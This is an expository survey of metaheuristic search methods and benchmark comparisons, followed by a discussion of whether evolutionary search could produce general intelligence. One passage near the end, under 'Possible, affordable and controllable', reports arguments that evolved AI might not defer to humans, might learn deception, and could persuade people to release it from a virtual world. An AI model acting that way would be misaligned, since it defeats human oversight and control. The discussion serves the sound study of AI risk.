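Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. For example, the formula 3 + 2 × d might estimate the minutes needed to reach a customer d kilometres away. Its tree has the plus sign at the top, with 3 on one branch and the multiplication sign on the other, and 2 and d below the multiplication sign. Crossover swaps a branch of one program with a branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one. Replacing 2 × d with d − 1 gives 3 + (d − 1), which the computer can still run. Random changes to the characters of ordinary program text would mostly produce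 something it can't run. Even with trees, each operation has to accept whatever value another produces, so designers often make division by zero return a fixed number.

A program that runs can still be useless, and most random edits to a good program make it much worse. Suppose the right formula is 3 + 2 × d, and the search may replace any one symbol, swapping an operation for another of +, − and ×, or a term for another of 2, 3 and d. For a customer 10 kilometres away (d = 10), the right answer is 23 minutes. Of the ten possible edits, one gives 22 and the other nine are wrong by at least 7 minutes, with answers ranging from −17 to 103. By contrast, a 2-opt change to a tour of 200 stops replaces two of its 201 legs, so the new tour is usually about as good as the old one. Search by small changes depends on this similarity in quality between parents and offspring, which Altenberg found people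 were assuming. The similarity is weaker in programs, which is one reason researchers later turned to language models to propose the edits.

Programs also tend to grow during a run without getting better, which researchers call bloat. For example, the formula 3 + 2 × d + 0 × (…) gives the same answers whatever is in the brackets. If the brackets hold 45 symbols and the working part has five, about nine in ten random edits will leave the answers unchanged. Most edits to the working part do harm, so a padded program has more children that are as good as itself, and selection can favour the padding even though it doesn't improve the program's own score. Random variation also drifts towards length, because many more long programs than short ones give the same answers. Bloat slows each evaluation and wastes more and more edits on code that has no effect. Designers usually limit program size or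 penalise length. Some have also used genetic programming to evolve its own variation operators.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies began with physical experiments, rather than with bit strings as genetic algorithms did. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, trace the method to June 1964, when students at the Technical University of Berlin were adjusting a jointed plate in turbulent air. The students changed all the variables at once, mostly by small random amounts, and kept the new setting unless it was worse. This worked better than changing one variable at a time or following an estimated slope.

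They later used the method to design a nozzle for hot water. They let the search duplicate or delete segments, which changed both the nozzle's length and the number of variables. The resulting shape was the best then known for the purpose, but it was so odd that understanding the physics behind it took a while.

Most evolution strategies now work on lists of real numbers. Mutation adds a random amount from a normal distribution to each number, and the standard deviation σ of that distribution is the step size. The best step size changes during a run. Very small steps improve the solution about half the time, but only slightly, while very large ones nearly always fail. In 1971, Ingo Rechenberg analysed two quite different test functions and found that progress was fastest when roughly one mutation in five succeeded. The resulting rule is to enlarge the steps if more than a fifth of recent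 mutations succeeded and to shrink them if fewer did.

A second method lets the step sizes evolve together with the solution. Each candidate carries its own step sizes, one for each variable, and passes them on to its offspring with small random changes. The lecture notes *Evolutionary Strategies* give the standard form as

σᵢ′ = σᵢ · exp(τ′·N + τ·Nᵢ),

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + σᵢ′ · Zᵢ.

N, Nᵢ and Zᵢ are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. N is the same for all the variables, so it makes all the steps longer or shorter together, while Nᵢ changes each one separately. The constants τ and τ′ set how fast the step sizes can change. The program changes the step sizes before using them to move the candidate, so candidates with suitable step sizes tend to end up in better places, and selection keeps their step sizes along with them.

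The number of parents is written μ and the number of offspring λ. In "plus" selection, the next parents are the best μ of the parents and offspring together. In "comma" selection, they are the best μ of the offspring alone, even if a parent was better. Comma selection can therefore discard the best solution found so far, which Beyer and Schwefel recall struck critics in the 1970s as absurd. But under plus selection, a good candidate with a poor step size can survive for a long time, and the search may stall because its steps have become too small. Comma selection removes such candidates, although it can move away from the optimum altogether if the steps are too large.

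### CMA-ES

Separate step sizes don't help much when variables have to change together. Suppose a search has to minimise

100(x + y)² + (x − y)².

The low ground is a narrow diagonal valley. Increasing x alone soon makes the result worse, but increasing x while reducing y by the same amount makes it only slightly worse. The best steps are about ten times as long along the valley as across it.

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, learns such directions from its own successes. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) calls it the most popular and most efficient evolution strategy. As Hansen (2016) explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, each generation draws λ candidates from the distribution

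x ~ m + σ · N(0, C).

Here m is the centre of the search, σ is the overall step size, and the covariance matrix C sets how long the steps are in each direction and which variables tend to change together. After evaluating the candidates, the program moves m to a weighted average of the best μ of them, with the most weight on the best. It then updates the matrix:

C′ = (1 − c₁ − c_μ) · C + c₁ · p pᵀ + c_μ · Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ.

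The first term keeps most of the old matrix. In the last term, each yᵢ is the step from the old centre to one of the best candidates, divided by σ, and wᵢ is its weight. This term makes recently successful directions more likely. The vector p records the centre's movement over several generations, so it can capture a steady trend that might not show up in a single small population. In the diagonal valley, successful steps mostly increase one variable and decrease the other. C soon reflects this pattern, and later candidates spread out along the valley.

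The program adjusts σ using a similar record of the centre's recent moves. It raises σ if those moves add up to a longer path than random selection would give, which means they have mostly pointed the same way, and lowers σ if they have largely cancelled out.

For a smooth bowl-shaped function, the ideal C is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the function curves. Hansen says there is strong evidence for this but no rigorous proof. CMA-ES thus uses only a ranking of the candidates to learn roughly what Newton-type methods calculate from derivatives. The drawback is the size of the matrix, which has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries for n variables. That is 55 entries for ten variables and about 500,000 for a thousand. For a billion it would be 5 × 10¹⁷, so people who train language models with evolution strategies do without the full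 matrix.

Of the methods covered so far, evolution strategies come closest to improving themselves, because they learn which steps to try during a run. But the step lengths and directions they learn are fitted to one problem, and the rule for learning them stays fixed, like the rules of annealing and tabu search. The standard version of CMA-ES, for example, keeps the learning rates c₁ and c_μ constant. The method in the 2014 paper adapts such settings during the run, but by another fixed rule.

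### Differential evolution, particle swarms and ant colonies

Differential evolution, one of three other population methods from the 1990s, takes its steps from the differences between existing candidates. To try to improve a candidate, the program picks three others, a, b and c, and calculates a + F(b − c), where F is a constant. If F is 0.5, a is (10, 4), b is (7, 5) and c is (3, 6), the result is (12, 3.5). The program replaces some of the original candidate's numbers with these and keeps the new version if it is at least as good. As the candidates become more alike, the differences between them shrink, so the steps get shorter without a separate rule.

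Particle swarm optimisation gives each candidate x a velocity v, and stores the best position p that this candidate has visited and the best position g that any has visited. At each step

v′ = w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x),

x′ = x + v′,

where w, c₁ and c₂ are constants and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each candidate thus keeps some of its previous motion and turns partly towards the two best positions. There is usually no selection, because every candidate survives and only the stored positions improve.

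Ant colony optimisation builds each solution from scratch, one piece at a time, and keeps a table of how useful each piece has been. For tours, every leg has a weight, and the program is more likely to choose a next stop if the leg to it has a high weight and a short driving time. If all the weights are equal and the probability is inversely proportional to the time, the van leaving the depot has a 50% chance of going first to A, 25% to B, 14% to D and 11% to C. After each round, the program reduces all the weights slightly and raises those of the legs in good tours. This form of the method isn't a black-box search, because it uses the driving times directly.

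### Memetic algorithms

Crossover and random mutation are good at producing varied candidates but slow at the last small improvements. Memetic algorithms, which Pablo Moscato named in 1989, therefore add local search, improving each child by hill climbing or a similar method before it joins the population. The crossover for tours described above gave the 54-minute tour A-B-D-C, and a single 2-opt change, reversing the last three stops, turns it into the best tour, at 50 minutes. When local search runs to the end for every child, the population consists only of local optima, and crossover is meant to combine their best features. Helsgaun combined good solutions in much the same way by merging 47 Korean bar tours into a better one.

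The improved child can replace the original, or the original can stay in the population with the score of its improved version. Replacing it usually speeds up the search but can make the population converge too early. Local search may take hundreds of evaluations per child, so a designer with a fixed budget must choose between improving a few children thoroughly and trying many more with little or no local search.

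## Where metaheuristics work well, and where specialised methods beat them

Metaheuristics work well when evaluating a candidate takes little time or compute, similar candidates get similar scores, no usable gradient exists, a good solution is enough even if it isn't optimal, and someone has found a sound way to represent the candidates. When one of these conditions fails, a specialised method is often better, and sometimes no known method works well.

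The time each evaluation takes limits how many candidates a search can test. A genetic algorithm with 100 candidates per generation makes 10,000 evaluations over 100 generations. That takes ten seconds if each evaluation takes a millisecond, but more than a year if each takes an hour.

When similar candidates have similar scores, a metaheuristic can use the scores to decide which candidates to try next. A four-digit lock either opens or stays shut, so a search has to try about 5,000 of the 10,000 combinations on average. If the lock also showed how many digits were right, changing one digit at a time would open it in at most 37 tries.

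### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission provided a problem that met all these conditions. Its three satellites, each about half a metre across, needed small antennas that worked over a wide range of angles. A simulator can calculate how a bent wire will radiate, but engineers have no formula for the best shape, partly because any metal nearby affects the signal. According to *Computer scientists at NASA are building software programs that design hardware*, the software therefore designed each antenna as if it were attached to the spacecraft.

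In one version of the search, Linden, Hornby and colleagues represented an antenna as a small program for building it. One command added a piece of wire of a given length, and three others changed the direction of the next piece. An evolutionary algorithm varied these programs, and the simulator tested the resulting antennas. The objective function multiplied three penalties, one for a poor electrical match with the radio and two for a weak signal at the required angles.

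The engineers first restricted the search to antennas with four identical arms, so the algorithm had to evolve only one. Then NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, where the antenna also had to work straight along its axis. A symmetrical antenna with four arms has no signal in that direction, so further searching among these designs would have been useless. The engineers switched to a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been hard to make precisely. They also changed the objective to favour an even signal all the way round, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute.

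They had a new design and a prototype within a month. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, and NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes their antennas as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of conventional antennas was 38% efficient, a pair of evolved ones was 93% efficient, and one of each was 80% efficient. The evolved design took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one. This is good evidence that the search was worth running, although it compares the result with only one contractor's design. A hill climber with the same simulator and building commands might have done as well, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution was the best way to search. For a later communications satellite,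 the group combined an evolutionary algorithm with a hill climber and found one design that met two sets of requirements. NASA had planned to use two kinds of antenna to meet them.

### Scheduling and routing

Scheduling and routing usually meet the conditions too. Moving one customer to another van changes the total cost only a little, and a computer can work out the change almost at once. Real plans also have to respect delivery times, van capacity and drivers' hours, which a planner can handle by adding penalties to the objective. A proof that no better plan exists is worth little when the driving times are estimates. Glover and Sörensen say that metaheuristics are often better than exact methods on large or complicated problems, because they offer a better trade-off between solution quality and computing time.

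People have used guided local search for vehicle routing, staff scheduling and radio frequency allocation. When hill climbing stops, the program penalises features of the current solution, such as long legs in a route, so that the search moves elsewhere. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Google had deployed a rule found by AlphaEvolve to schedule jobs in its data centres. AlphaEvolve is a search in which a language model writes the candidate programs.

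### The travelling salesman comparison

The travelling salesman problem is a hard test for metaheuristics because researchers have spent decades developing specialised methods for it. In *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, Johnson and McGeoch (1997) compared many methods, running the main ones on the same problems and the same 150 MHz computer. They measured each tour against the Held-Karp bound, a lower bound on tour length like the one in the Korean project. According to *Asymptotic experimental analysis for the Held-Karp traveling salesman bound*, computers could calculate this bound exactly for 30,000 cities or more and approximate it well for up to a million.

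These are the average results for 1,000 cities placed at random on a square. The best possible tour is typically 0.6% to 0.8% above the bound.

| Method | Percent above the bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2-opt | 4.9 | 0.34 |
| 3-opt, which replaces up to three legs at a time | 3.1 | 0.41 |
| Lin-Kernighan | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| Simulated annealing, basic version | 4.0 | 3,170 |
| Simulated annealing, improved version | 2.0 | 229 |
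| The same with ten times as many trials | 1.6 | 1,910 |
| Best of 1,000 Lin-Kernighan runs | 1.3 | 478 |
| Iterated Lin-Kernighan, 1,000 rounds | 0.9 | 40 |

Lin-Kernighan, which Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published in 1973, chains simple changes together. It removes a leg, which turns the tour into a path, and joins one end of the path to a nearby city. It then removes one of that city's old legs, which leaves a new loose end, and repeats. At every step it calculates how long the tour would be if it closed the path, and it keeps the best tour found. It adds a new leg only if the path and that leg together are shorter than the best tour so far, and it never removes a leg it has added. The rule against removing added legs works like a tabu list, although the method is about 15 years older than tabu search.

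The basic version of annealing took more than 7,500 times as long as 3-opt and produced worse tours. It chose at random among roughly 500,000 possible 2-opt changes, most of which would join distant cities. Johnson and McGeoch restricted new legs to each city's 20 nearest neighbours, which cut the time from 3,170 seconds to 81 and slightly improved the tours. In runs with ten times as many trials, they then cut the time from 758 seconds to 229 by starting from a reasonable tour at a lower temperature. A black-box search could not have used the first improvement, because it has no access to the distances between cities.

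For genetic algorithms, the best comparison is on a standard problem with 532 cities. Johnson and McGeoch report some of the results relative to the best tour, which is 0.97% above the Held-Karp bound. Converted to the same scale, they are:

| Method | Percent above the bound | Approximate time on the same computer |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-Kernighan, one run | 1.91 | 2 seconds |
| Genetic algorithm with 2-opt | 1.16 | 1 to 3 hours |
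| Simulated annealing, best of four runs | 1.15 | 1 hour |
| Lin-Kernighan, best of 500 runs | 1.12 | 10 minutes |
| Iterated Lin-Kernighan, 532 rounds | 1.03 | 29 seconds |

The genetic algorithm ran on 64 slower processors, so its time is an estimate. It is also a memetic algorithm, meaning that it adds local search, which Johnson and McGeoch found essential for competitive results on this problem. In another group's experiment on the same cities, a genetic algorithm with 2-opt as its local search ended 2.99% above the best tour. With Lin-Kernighan instead of 2-opt and the same running time, it ended 0.17% above, even though it completed fewer generations.

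Iterated Lin-Kernighan, which gave the best tours for its running time in both tables, is itself a metaheuristic. It is the iterated local search described earlier, with Lin-Kernighan in place of simple hill climbing. Johnson and McGeoch trace it to a "genetic" algorithm with a population of one, which could use only mutation. The general strategy helped, since kicks produced better tours than 1,000 separate restarts in less than a tenth of the time. But it worked this well because each kick was followed by a run of Lin-Kernighan, an excellent specialised heuristic.

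Annealing did much worse when the distances were random numbers rather than distances between points on a map. With 1,000 cities, its tour was still 99% above the bound after 2,250 seconds, while Lin-Kernighan got within 4% in two seconds. A single run of 2-opt ended 70% above the bound because it started from a good tour. Annealing probably lost any advantage from its starting tour by accepting so many changes early on.

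Tabu search also did badly. One version took four hours to find a tour of 1,000 cities, on a computer perhaps 15 times slower, and the tour was longer than those 2-opt usually finds. It spent much of that time examining many possible moves before each step, whereas 2-opt can skip any that would lengthen the tour.

These results probably make metaheuristics look weaker than they are on most problems. Johnson and McGeoch stress that the travelling salesman problem is unusual, because few hard problems have a heuristic as fast and effective as Lin-Kernighan. Without one, annealing can be a sensible choice. The improved version of annealing reached 2.0% in 229 seconds, while the best of 10,000 runs of 2-opt reached only 3.4% in 517 seconds.

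### Where exact solvers and gradient descent win

Exact solvers do well when they can rule out many candidates at once. In the delivery example, every tour uses two legs at each location. Adding up the two shortest legs at each location and halving the total therefore gives a time that no tour can beat, here 42 minutes. For tours that include the 22-minute leg between the depot and C, the same calculation gives at least 53 minutes. A planner who already has the 52-minute tour can therefore discard six of the twelve tours without evaluating any of them.

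Real solvers use much tighter bounds. By the mid-1990s they routinely solved 100-city problems in a few minutes and problems with about 1,000 cities in hours or days. The record was 7,397 cities, which took three to four years of processor time. The Korean tour of 81,998 bars is more than ten times that size. Exact methods lose their advantage when the bounds are loose, because they can then discard few candidates. They also lose it when the objective comes from a simulator, because there is no formula to relax.

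Gradient descent does well when the variables can change smoothly and the program can calculate the slope. Suppose an objective with 1,000 variables is shaped like a round bowl. An evolution strategy with the best possible step size needs about 3,400 evaluations to halve its distance from the bottom. A computer can calculate all 1,000 slopes in roughly the time of a few evaluations, and together they give the exact direction to the bottom. Engineers therefore normally use gradient descent to train neural networks, which can have billions of variables.

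The order of stops in a tour has no gradient, and replacing it with something smoother does not necessarily help. In one attempt, researchers placed a flexible loop on the map and gradually pulled it towards the cities until it became a tour. Johnson and McGeoch found that for tours of more than 100 cities, this did not match the simple 2-opt method. Gradients are also of little use when most small changes leave the score unchanged, as with a program that either passes a test or fails it.

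### New names for old methods

The success of annealing and genetic algorithms led many researchers to look for other processes to imitate. Hundreds of methods are now named after animals, weather, sports or musicians. Kenneth Sörensen, an operations researcher, argued in *Metaheuristics – the metaphor exposed* (2015) that this work threatened to lead the field away from scientific rigour. In an open letter that Sörensen also signed, Campelo, Aranha and colleagues complained that dozens of these methods had no clear motivation beyond their authors' wish to publish.

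The most detailed evidence that metaheuristics presented as new reuse older ideas concerns six methods, which together had about 28,000 citations by June 2022. In *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) rewrote each method in ordinary mathematical terms and compared its parts with older methods. They found no new idea in any of them. The antlion method used concepts from evolution strategies, and the other five used concepts from particle swarms. The grey wolf method, published in 2014, moves each candidate solution towards the three best ones, which its inventors call alpha, beta and delta wolves. Some particle swarm methods from 2008 already moved candidates towards a combination of two or more others.

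Camacho-Villalón and colleagues also found that the animals' behaviour could not explain most of the design choices. The original papers described at length how remarkable the animals were, but often left unclear what the behaviour was supposed to optimise. Some inventors justify new methods by citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern performance averaged over all possible problems. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues consider this a misunderstanding of the theorems.

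Weak tests helped such methods look good. According to Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, papers proposing them often use a few easy problems or compare the new method with old ones that are far from the best available. The choice of test functions can also favour a method by accident. Many standard functions have their minimum at zero, in the centre of the search space, so a method that tends to shrink all the variables towards zero finds it quickly. Moving the minimum elsewhere removes the advantage. In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), Jakub Kudela tested 90 methods for a bias towards the centre and found it in more than half.

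Others defend the newer methods by their results. Dokeroglu, Sevinc and colleagues, in *A survey on new generation metaheuristic algorithms*, selected 14 methods introduced since 2000, including the grey wolf, whale, firefly and bat methods. They required each to have many citations, some novelty, and reports that it had outperformed at least some classical methods. They argue that wide use by other scientists confirms a method's efficiency, though they acknowledge a lack of theoretical foundations. Wide use does suggest that a method gives acceptable answers, but a particle swarm under another name would give them too. The travelling salesman results show that a basic version of annealing can be thousands of times slower than a good specialised heuristic, so beating some classical methods is also a low bar.

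Some charges of copying remain disputed. Dennis Weyland argued that harmony search, a 2001 method modelled on jazz improvisation, is a special case of evolution strategies, while its defenders say that its structure is different. The critics don't object to all metaphors. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues accept that natural processes have played an important part in the field's history. The comparison with cooling metal, for example, gave simulated annealing its rule for accepting worse solutions.

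The *Journal of Heuristics* now rejects papers that repackage old ideas in a new metaphor. Authors may still use a metaphor to develop a method, but they must describe the method in standard terms, such as "solution" instead of "bat" or "harmony".

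## The case that evolutionary search can produce general intelligence

The methods described so far solve problems that people have already defined. Some researchers argue that evolutionary search on a computer could also produce a mind able to learn and reason about almost anything, because evolution on Earth has produced one.

### The argument from human evolution

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

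1. Natural selection is a search by variation and selection.
2. It produced human minds.
3. Computers can run a search by variation and selection.
4. Therefore, such a search on a computer can produce minds.

Much of the appeal of evolutionary search is that natural selection works without understanding or foresight. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and organisms that reproduce more leave more copies of their genes. If that was enough to get from the first replicators to the human brain, people might produce intelligence in a similar way without first working out how it works.

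Alan Turing (1950) proposed something similar before genetic algorithms existed. He estimated that programming an adult mind by hand might take sixty people fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work. He suggested that it might be quicker to write a simpler "child machine" and teach it. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He thought the process should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would correct it.

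Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, turned the idea into a procedure for evolving finite-state machines. Such a machine reads one symbol at a time, and the symbol and the machine's current state determine its output and next state. The program mutates a machine at random, tests parent and offspring on everything observed so far, and keeps the one with the higher score. That machine then makes the next real decision.

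Suppose the task is to predict the sequence 011011011…. A machine with one state can use only the latest symbol, so it predicts at most two symbols in three correctly, because a 1 is sometimes followed by a 1 and sometimes by a 0. A machine with two states can also store the previous symbol and predict perfectly. The three researchers considered such prediction a prerequisite for intelligent behaviour. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel later recalled that the three had first offered the method as an alternative way to generate artificial intelligence.

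John Koza later promoted genetic programming as an "invention machine" because it had reproduced electronic circuits that people had patented. These circuits were evidence that evolved designs could match those of human inventors, although people still specified what each circuit had to do.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and that if evolution could do this, people probably can too, within centuries. He also argued that artificial evolution need not stop at the human level, because people could improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

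However, this argument supports artificial intelligence by any method, and Chalmers lists artificial evolution as only one candidate. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, therefore separate two arguments. The first is that because evolution produced human intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. The second is that evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers would themselves produce intelligence. Only the second supports evolutionary search in particular, and it also assumes that people will have enough computing power.

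### Programs can express any computation

Another argument for evolutionary search is that its search space can include programs with general intelligence. An evolutionary algorithm needs only candidates it can vary and a way to score them. If the candidates are programs in a general-purpose language, the space contains every possible computation. *Hyperagents* makes this claim for agents that rewrite their own Python code, arguing that they could in principle build any computable machine. If human reasoning is a kind of computation, the space must contain a program for it, as well as programs for better reasoning.

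Finite-state machines don't have this generality. For example, a machine with a fixed number of states cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of arbitrary length. The move from such machines to programs removed this limit.

But a search may not find a program just because the space contains it. Typing characters at random could also produce any program eventually, so generality alone supports random typing as much as it supports evolution. Even 1,000 bits, enough to store only a line or two of text, can be arranged in about 10³⁰¹ ways. The case for evolution depends on a path of small changes that leads to intelligence, with selection preserving useful ones along the way. Human evolution suggests that such a path exists for brains that develop in bodies, but it doesn't show that one exists for Python programs, where most random edits do serious damage.

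### Open-ended search and AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune presents the most developed version of the case in *AI-GAs* (2019), which proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn how to produce general intelligence. It would search for the structure of a neural network, the way the network learns, and the environments in which it learns. Clune's main evidence, besides human evolution, is that learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. In computer vision, for example, researchers first programmed systems by hand, then designed visual features for a learning algorithm to use, and from about 2012 let neural networks learn the features too.

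Clune thinks that choosing environments by how much they increase agents' intelligence would fail, even if people had a good measure of intelligence. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. If someone tried to evolve intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests and breeding from the best, all the bacteria would fail, and the test would provide no guidance until something about as intelligent as a human child had evolved.

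A score can also lead the search the wrong way. Rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, because it came from radar research, which would have seemed irrelevant to cooking at the time.

Open-ended search keeps producing new and increasingly complex things rather than pursuing a single target. It stores many of its results as possible stepping stones. Clune models this on nature, where one species creates opportunities for others. Gazelles make it possible for cheetahs to live, and cheetahs are home to microorganisms. Advocates expect open-ended search to go further than single-target search because it can preserve a useful step before anyone knows what the step will lead to.

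Clune and colleagues tried this on a small scale with a program called POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with neural networks that control a simulated robot:

1. The program trains a network on an easy course.
2. When the network does well enough, the program copies the course and changes it slightly.
3. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all the current networks nor too easy for any of them.
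4. It copies the network that does best on the new course and trains the copy there, while training continues on the old courses.

The program could also move networks between existing courses. In many cases, a network trained on another course replaced one that was stuck at a local optimum, and this eventually led to much better performance. This is direct evidence that stepping stones can help. But the courses differed only in their hills, gaps and obstacles, so the program could never have produced a robot that swims or plays chess. Clune makes the same criticism of programs that learn by playing against themselves, because a program that only plays Go will never learn to write poetry.

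To remedy this, Clune proposes a generator that could create any learning environment. The generator might have too many possibilities to search, and it would still need a rule for deciding which environments to keep. Clune suggests keeping those where agents with experience in other environments learn faster than beginners and still have something to learn, but admits to having no settled answer. Open-ended search therefore still needs a way to judge which environments are worth exploring, even though it doesn't have to measure intelligence.

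Clune also rejects the label "evolutionary approach". The outer search could use gradients or other methods, so an AI-generating algorithm could succeed without showing that metaheuristics can produce intelligence.

### Would we exist even if intelligence were extremely unlikely?

The second premise, that evolution produced human minds, leaves open how likely this was. Human-level intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, because of an observer-selection effect, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. If the true figure is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, simulating the evolution of one Earth-like planet would almost certainly produce no intelligent life.

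Shulman and Bostrom consider two ways of reasoning about this, which give different answers. The first uses the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which each person should reason as if randomly selected from some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The second adds the Self-Indication Assumption, under which a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers.

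Under the second assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it does, there should be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so our existence favours this hypothesis by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion with almost no biological evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are.

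Self-sampling alone doesn't show that intelligence is likely to evolve, since all evolved observers would find that it had evolved on their planet. But they needn't find that other animals had evolved similar abilities separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses developed memory and the use of tools, and so did crows and elephants. Getting from a primitive nervous system to these abilities therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But it could still have taken extraordinary luck to evolve the first nervous system, or to get from an animal like a crow to human-level intelligence.

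The timing of human evolution provides further evidence. Suppose intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in order within time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period. Among planets where all n steps happen in time, the share that finish at least this early is therefore about 0.8ⁿ:

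| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. The calculation limits the number of steps but not their difficulty, because a single step that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would leave the same pattern as a much easier one.

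The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our appearance on Earth to argue that intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason for the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence to be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If evolution usually needed much less time, we would expect to have appeared earlier, so it probably needs much more.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-sampling gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support. The argument also depends on which steps in evolution required luck, if any did. An extremely unlikely origin of life would be no obstacle to artificial intelligence, because a programmer doesn't have to evolve living cells, but an unlikely step in the evolution of the brain could be a serious one. The evidence from octopuses and crows is therefore useful even though it doesn't bear on how life began.

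### Learning that died with each generation

Culture, as well as natural selection, helped produce what people now think of as human intelligence. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) points out that in most species, animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they learn. Humans also pass on knowledge through culture.

Pope roughly estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that much of the rapid growth in human abilities came from preserving what people had learned rather than from a better search over genes.

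Pope was arguing against the forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, not against evolutionary search, but the comparison also weakens the second premise. Natural selection produced brains that could learn, and humans then spent thousands of generations building up the knowledge that modern people start from. A search that copied only genetic evolution might produce a capable learner with very little to learn from.

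Pope also considers it inefficient to train many learners from scratch just to choose between their designs. As of 2023, the best way known to use a given amount of computing was to train one large model. Clune's examples of learning to learn include MAML, a method that looks for starting settings from which a network can quickly learn new tasks. According to Pope, later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all the computing used to learn the individual tasks.

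Clune's proposal avoids part of this problem. POET copies a trained network to a new course with everything it has learned, much as a memetic algorithm can keep the improvements from local search. Clune also suggests putting populations into the generated environments so that they might develop language and culture. But a system that preserves more of what its members learn depends less on evolutionary search for its success.

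### Possible, affordable and controllable

The argument from human evolution shows at most that evolving intelligence on a computer is possible in principle. Doing so could still take too much computation to be practical. Shulman and Bostrom judge that copying evolution in a straightforward way is far beyond any foreseeable computer.

Advocates reply that nobody needs to copy all of evolution. Natural selection also acted on immune systems, digestion and other traits unrelated to intelligence, and kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could leave all this out, select directly for reasoning, and set gradually harder tests. Clune predicts that understanding how environments contributed to evolution will reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. These are good reasons to expect a reduction, but Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating whether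 it would be large enough.

Some shortcuts also weaken the argument from evolution. Turing's experimenter works out why a machine is failing and chooses the next change accordingly. That should be much faster than random mutation, but part of the intelligence then comes from the experimenter. Evolution on Earth is evidence that blind variation can work, but much weaker evidence about how far a search guided this way would get.

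Control is a separate problem, because a search that succeeds without anyone understanding intelligence may produce a mind that nobody understands. Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it. Chalmers warns that systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to humans. Clune adds that a competitive simulated world might favour violence and deception, and that general intelligence could appear suddenly, before researchers realised they were close. He therefore considers this route more dangerous than building an AI piece by piece.

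Chalmers replies that people can select for the behaviour they want and keep early systems in a virtual world while they study them. Such selection gives some control, but it is based on what a system does during tests, which may not reveal how it will behave elsewhere. Chalmers also thinks that a virtual world could not hold a far more intelligent system for long, because the system could persuade people to let it out. Clune defends the research by arguing that if this is the fastest route, someone will probably take it, so people should know about the risks and start safety work early.

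## The case that metaheuristics only optimise within limits people set

Sceptics accept that a search can find good solutions, but deny that this makes the search any more intelligent. A scheduling program that finds better schedules does not improve its own method of finding them. People choose the program's representation, variation operators, objective function and stopping rule, and a run changes none of them.

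A workshop has one machine and three jobs, which need 3, 1 and 2 hours. The planner wants to minimise the customers' total waiting time. In the order given, the jobs finish after 3, 4 and 6 hours, a total of 13. A search over the six possible orders would find that running the jobs from shortest to longest cuts the total to 10. A second machine would cut it to 7, but the search can never include that option, because every candidate is an order of jobs on a single machine. The search also gives all three customers equal weight, even if one of them is about to leave for a competitor, unless someone adds that to the objective.

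Genetic programming searches a much wider space, but people still set its limits. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists five things the user must specify before a run: the variables and constants that programs may use, the basic functions, the fitness measure, the settings, and the rule for stopping and choosing a result. If driving times depend on the time of day but the user supplies only the distance, no formula the search produces can account for the time of day.

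### A fixed procedure

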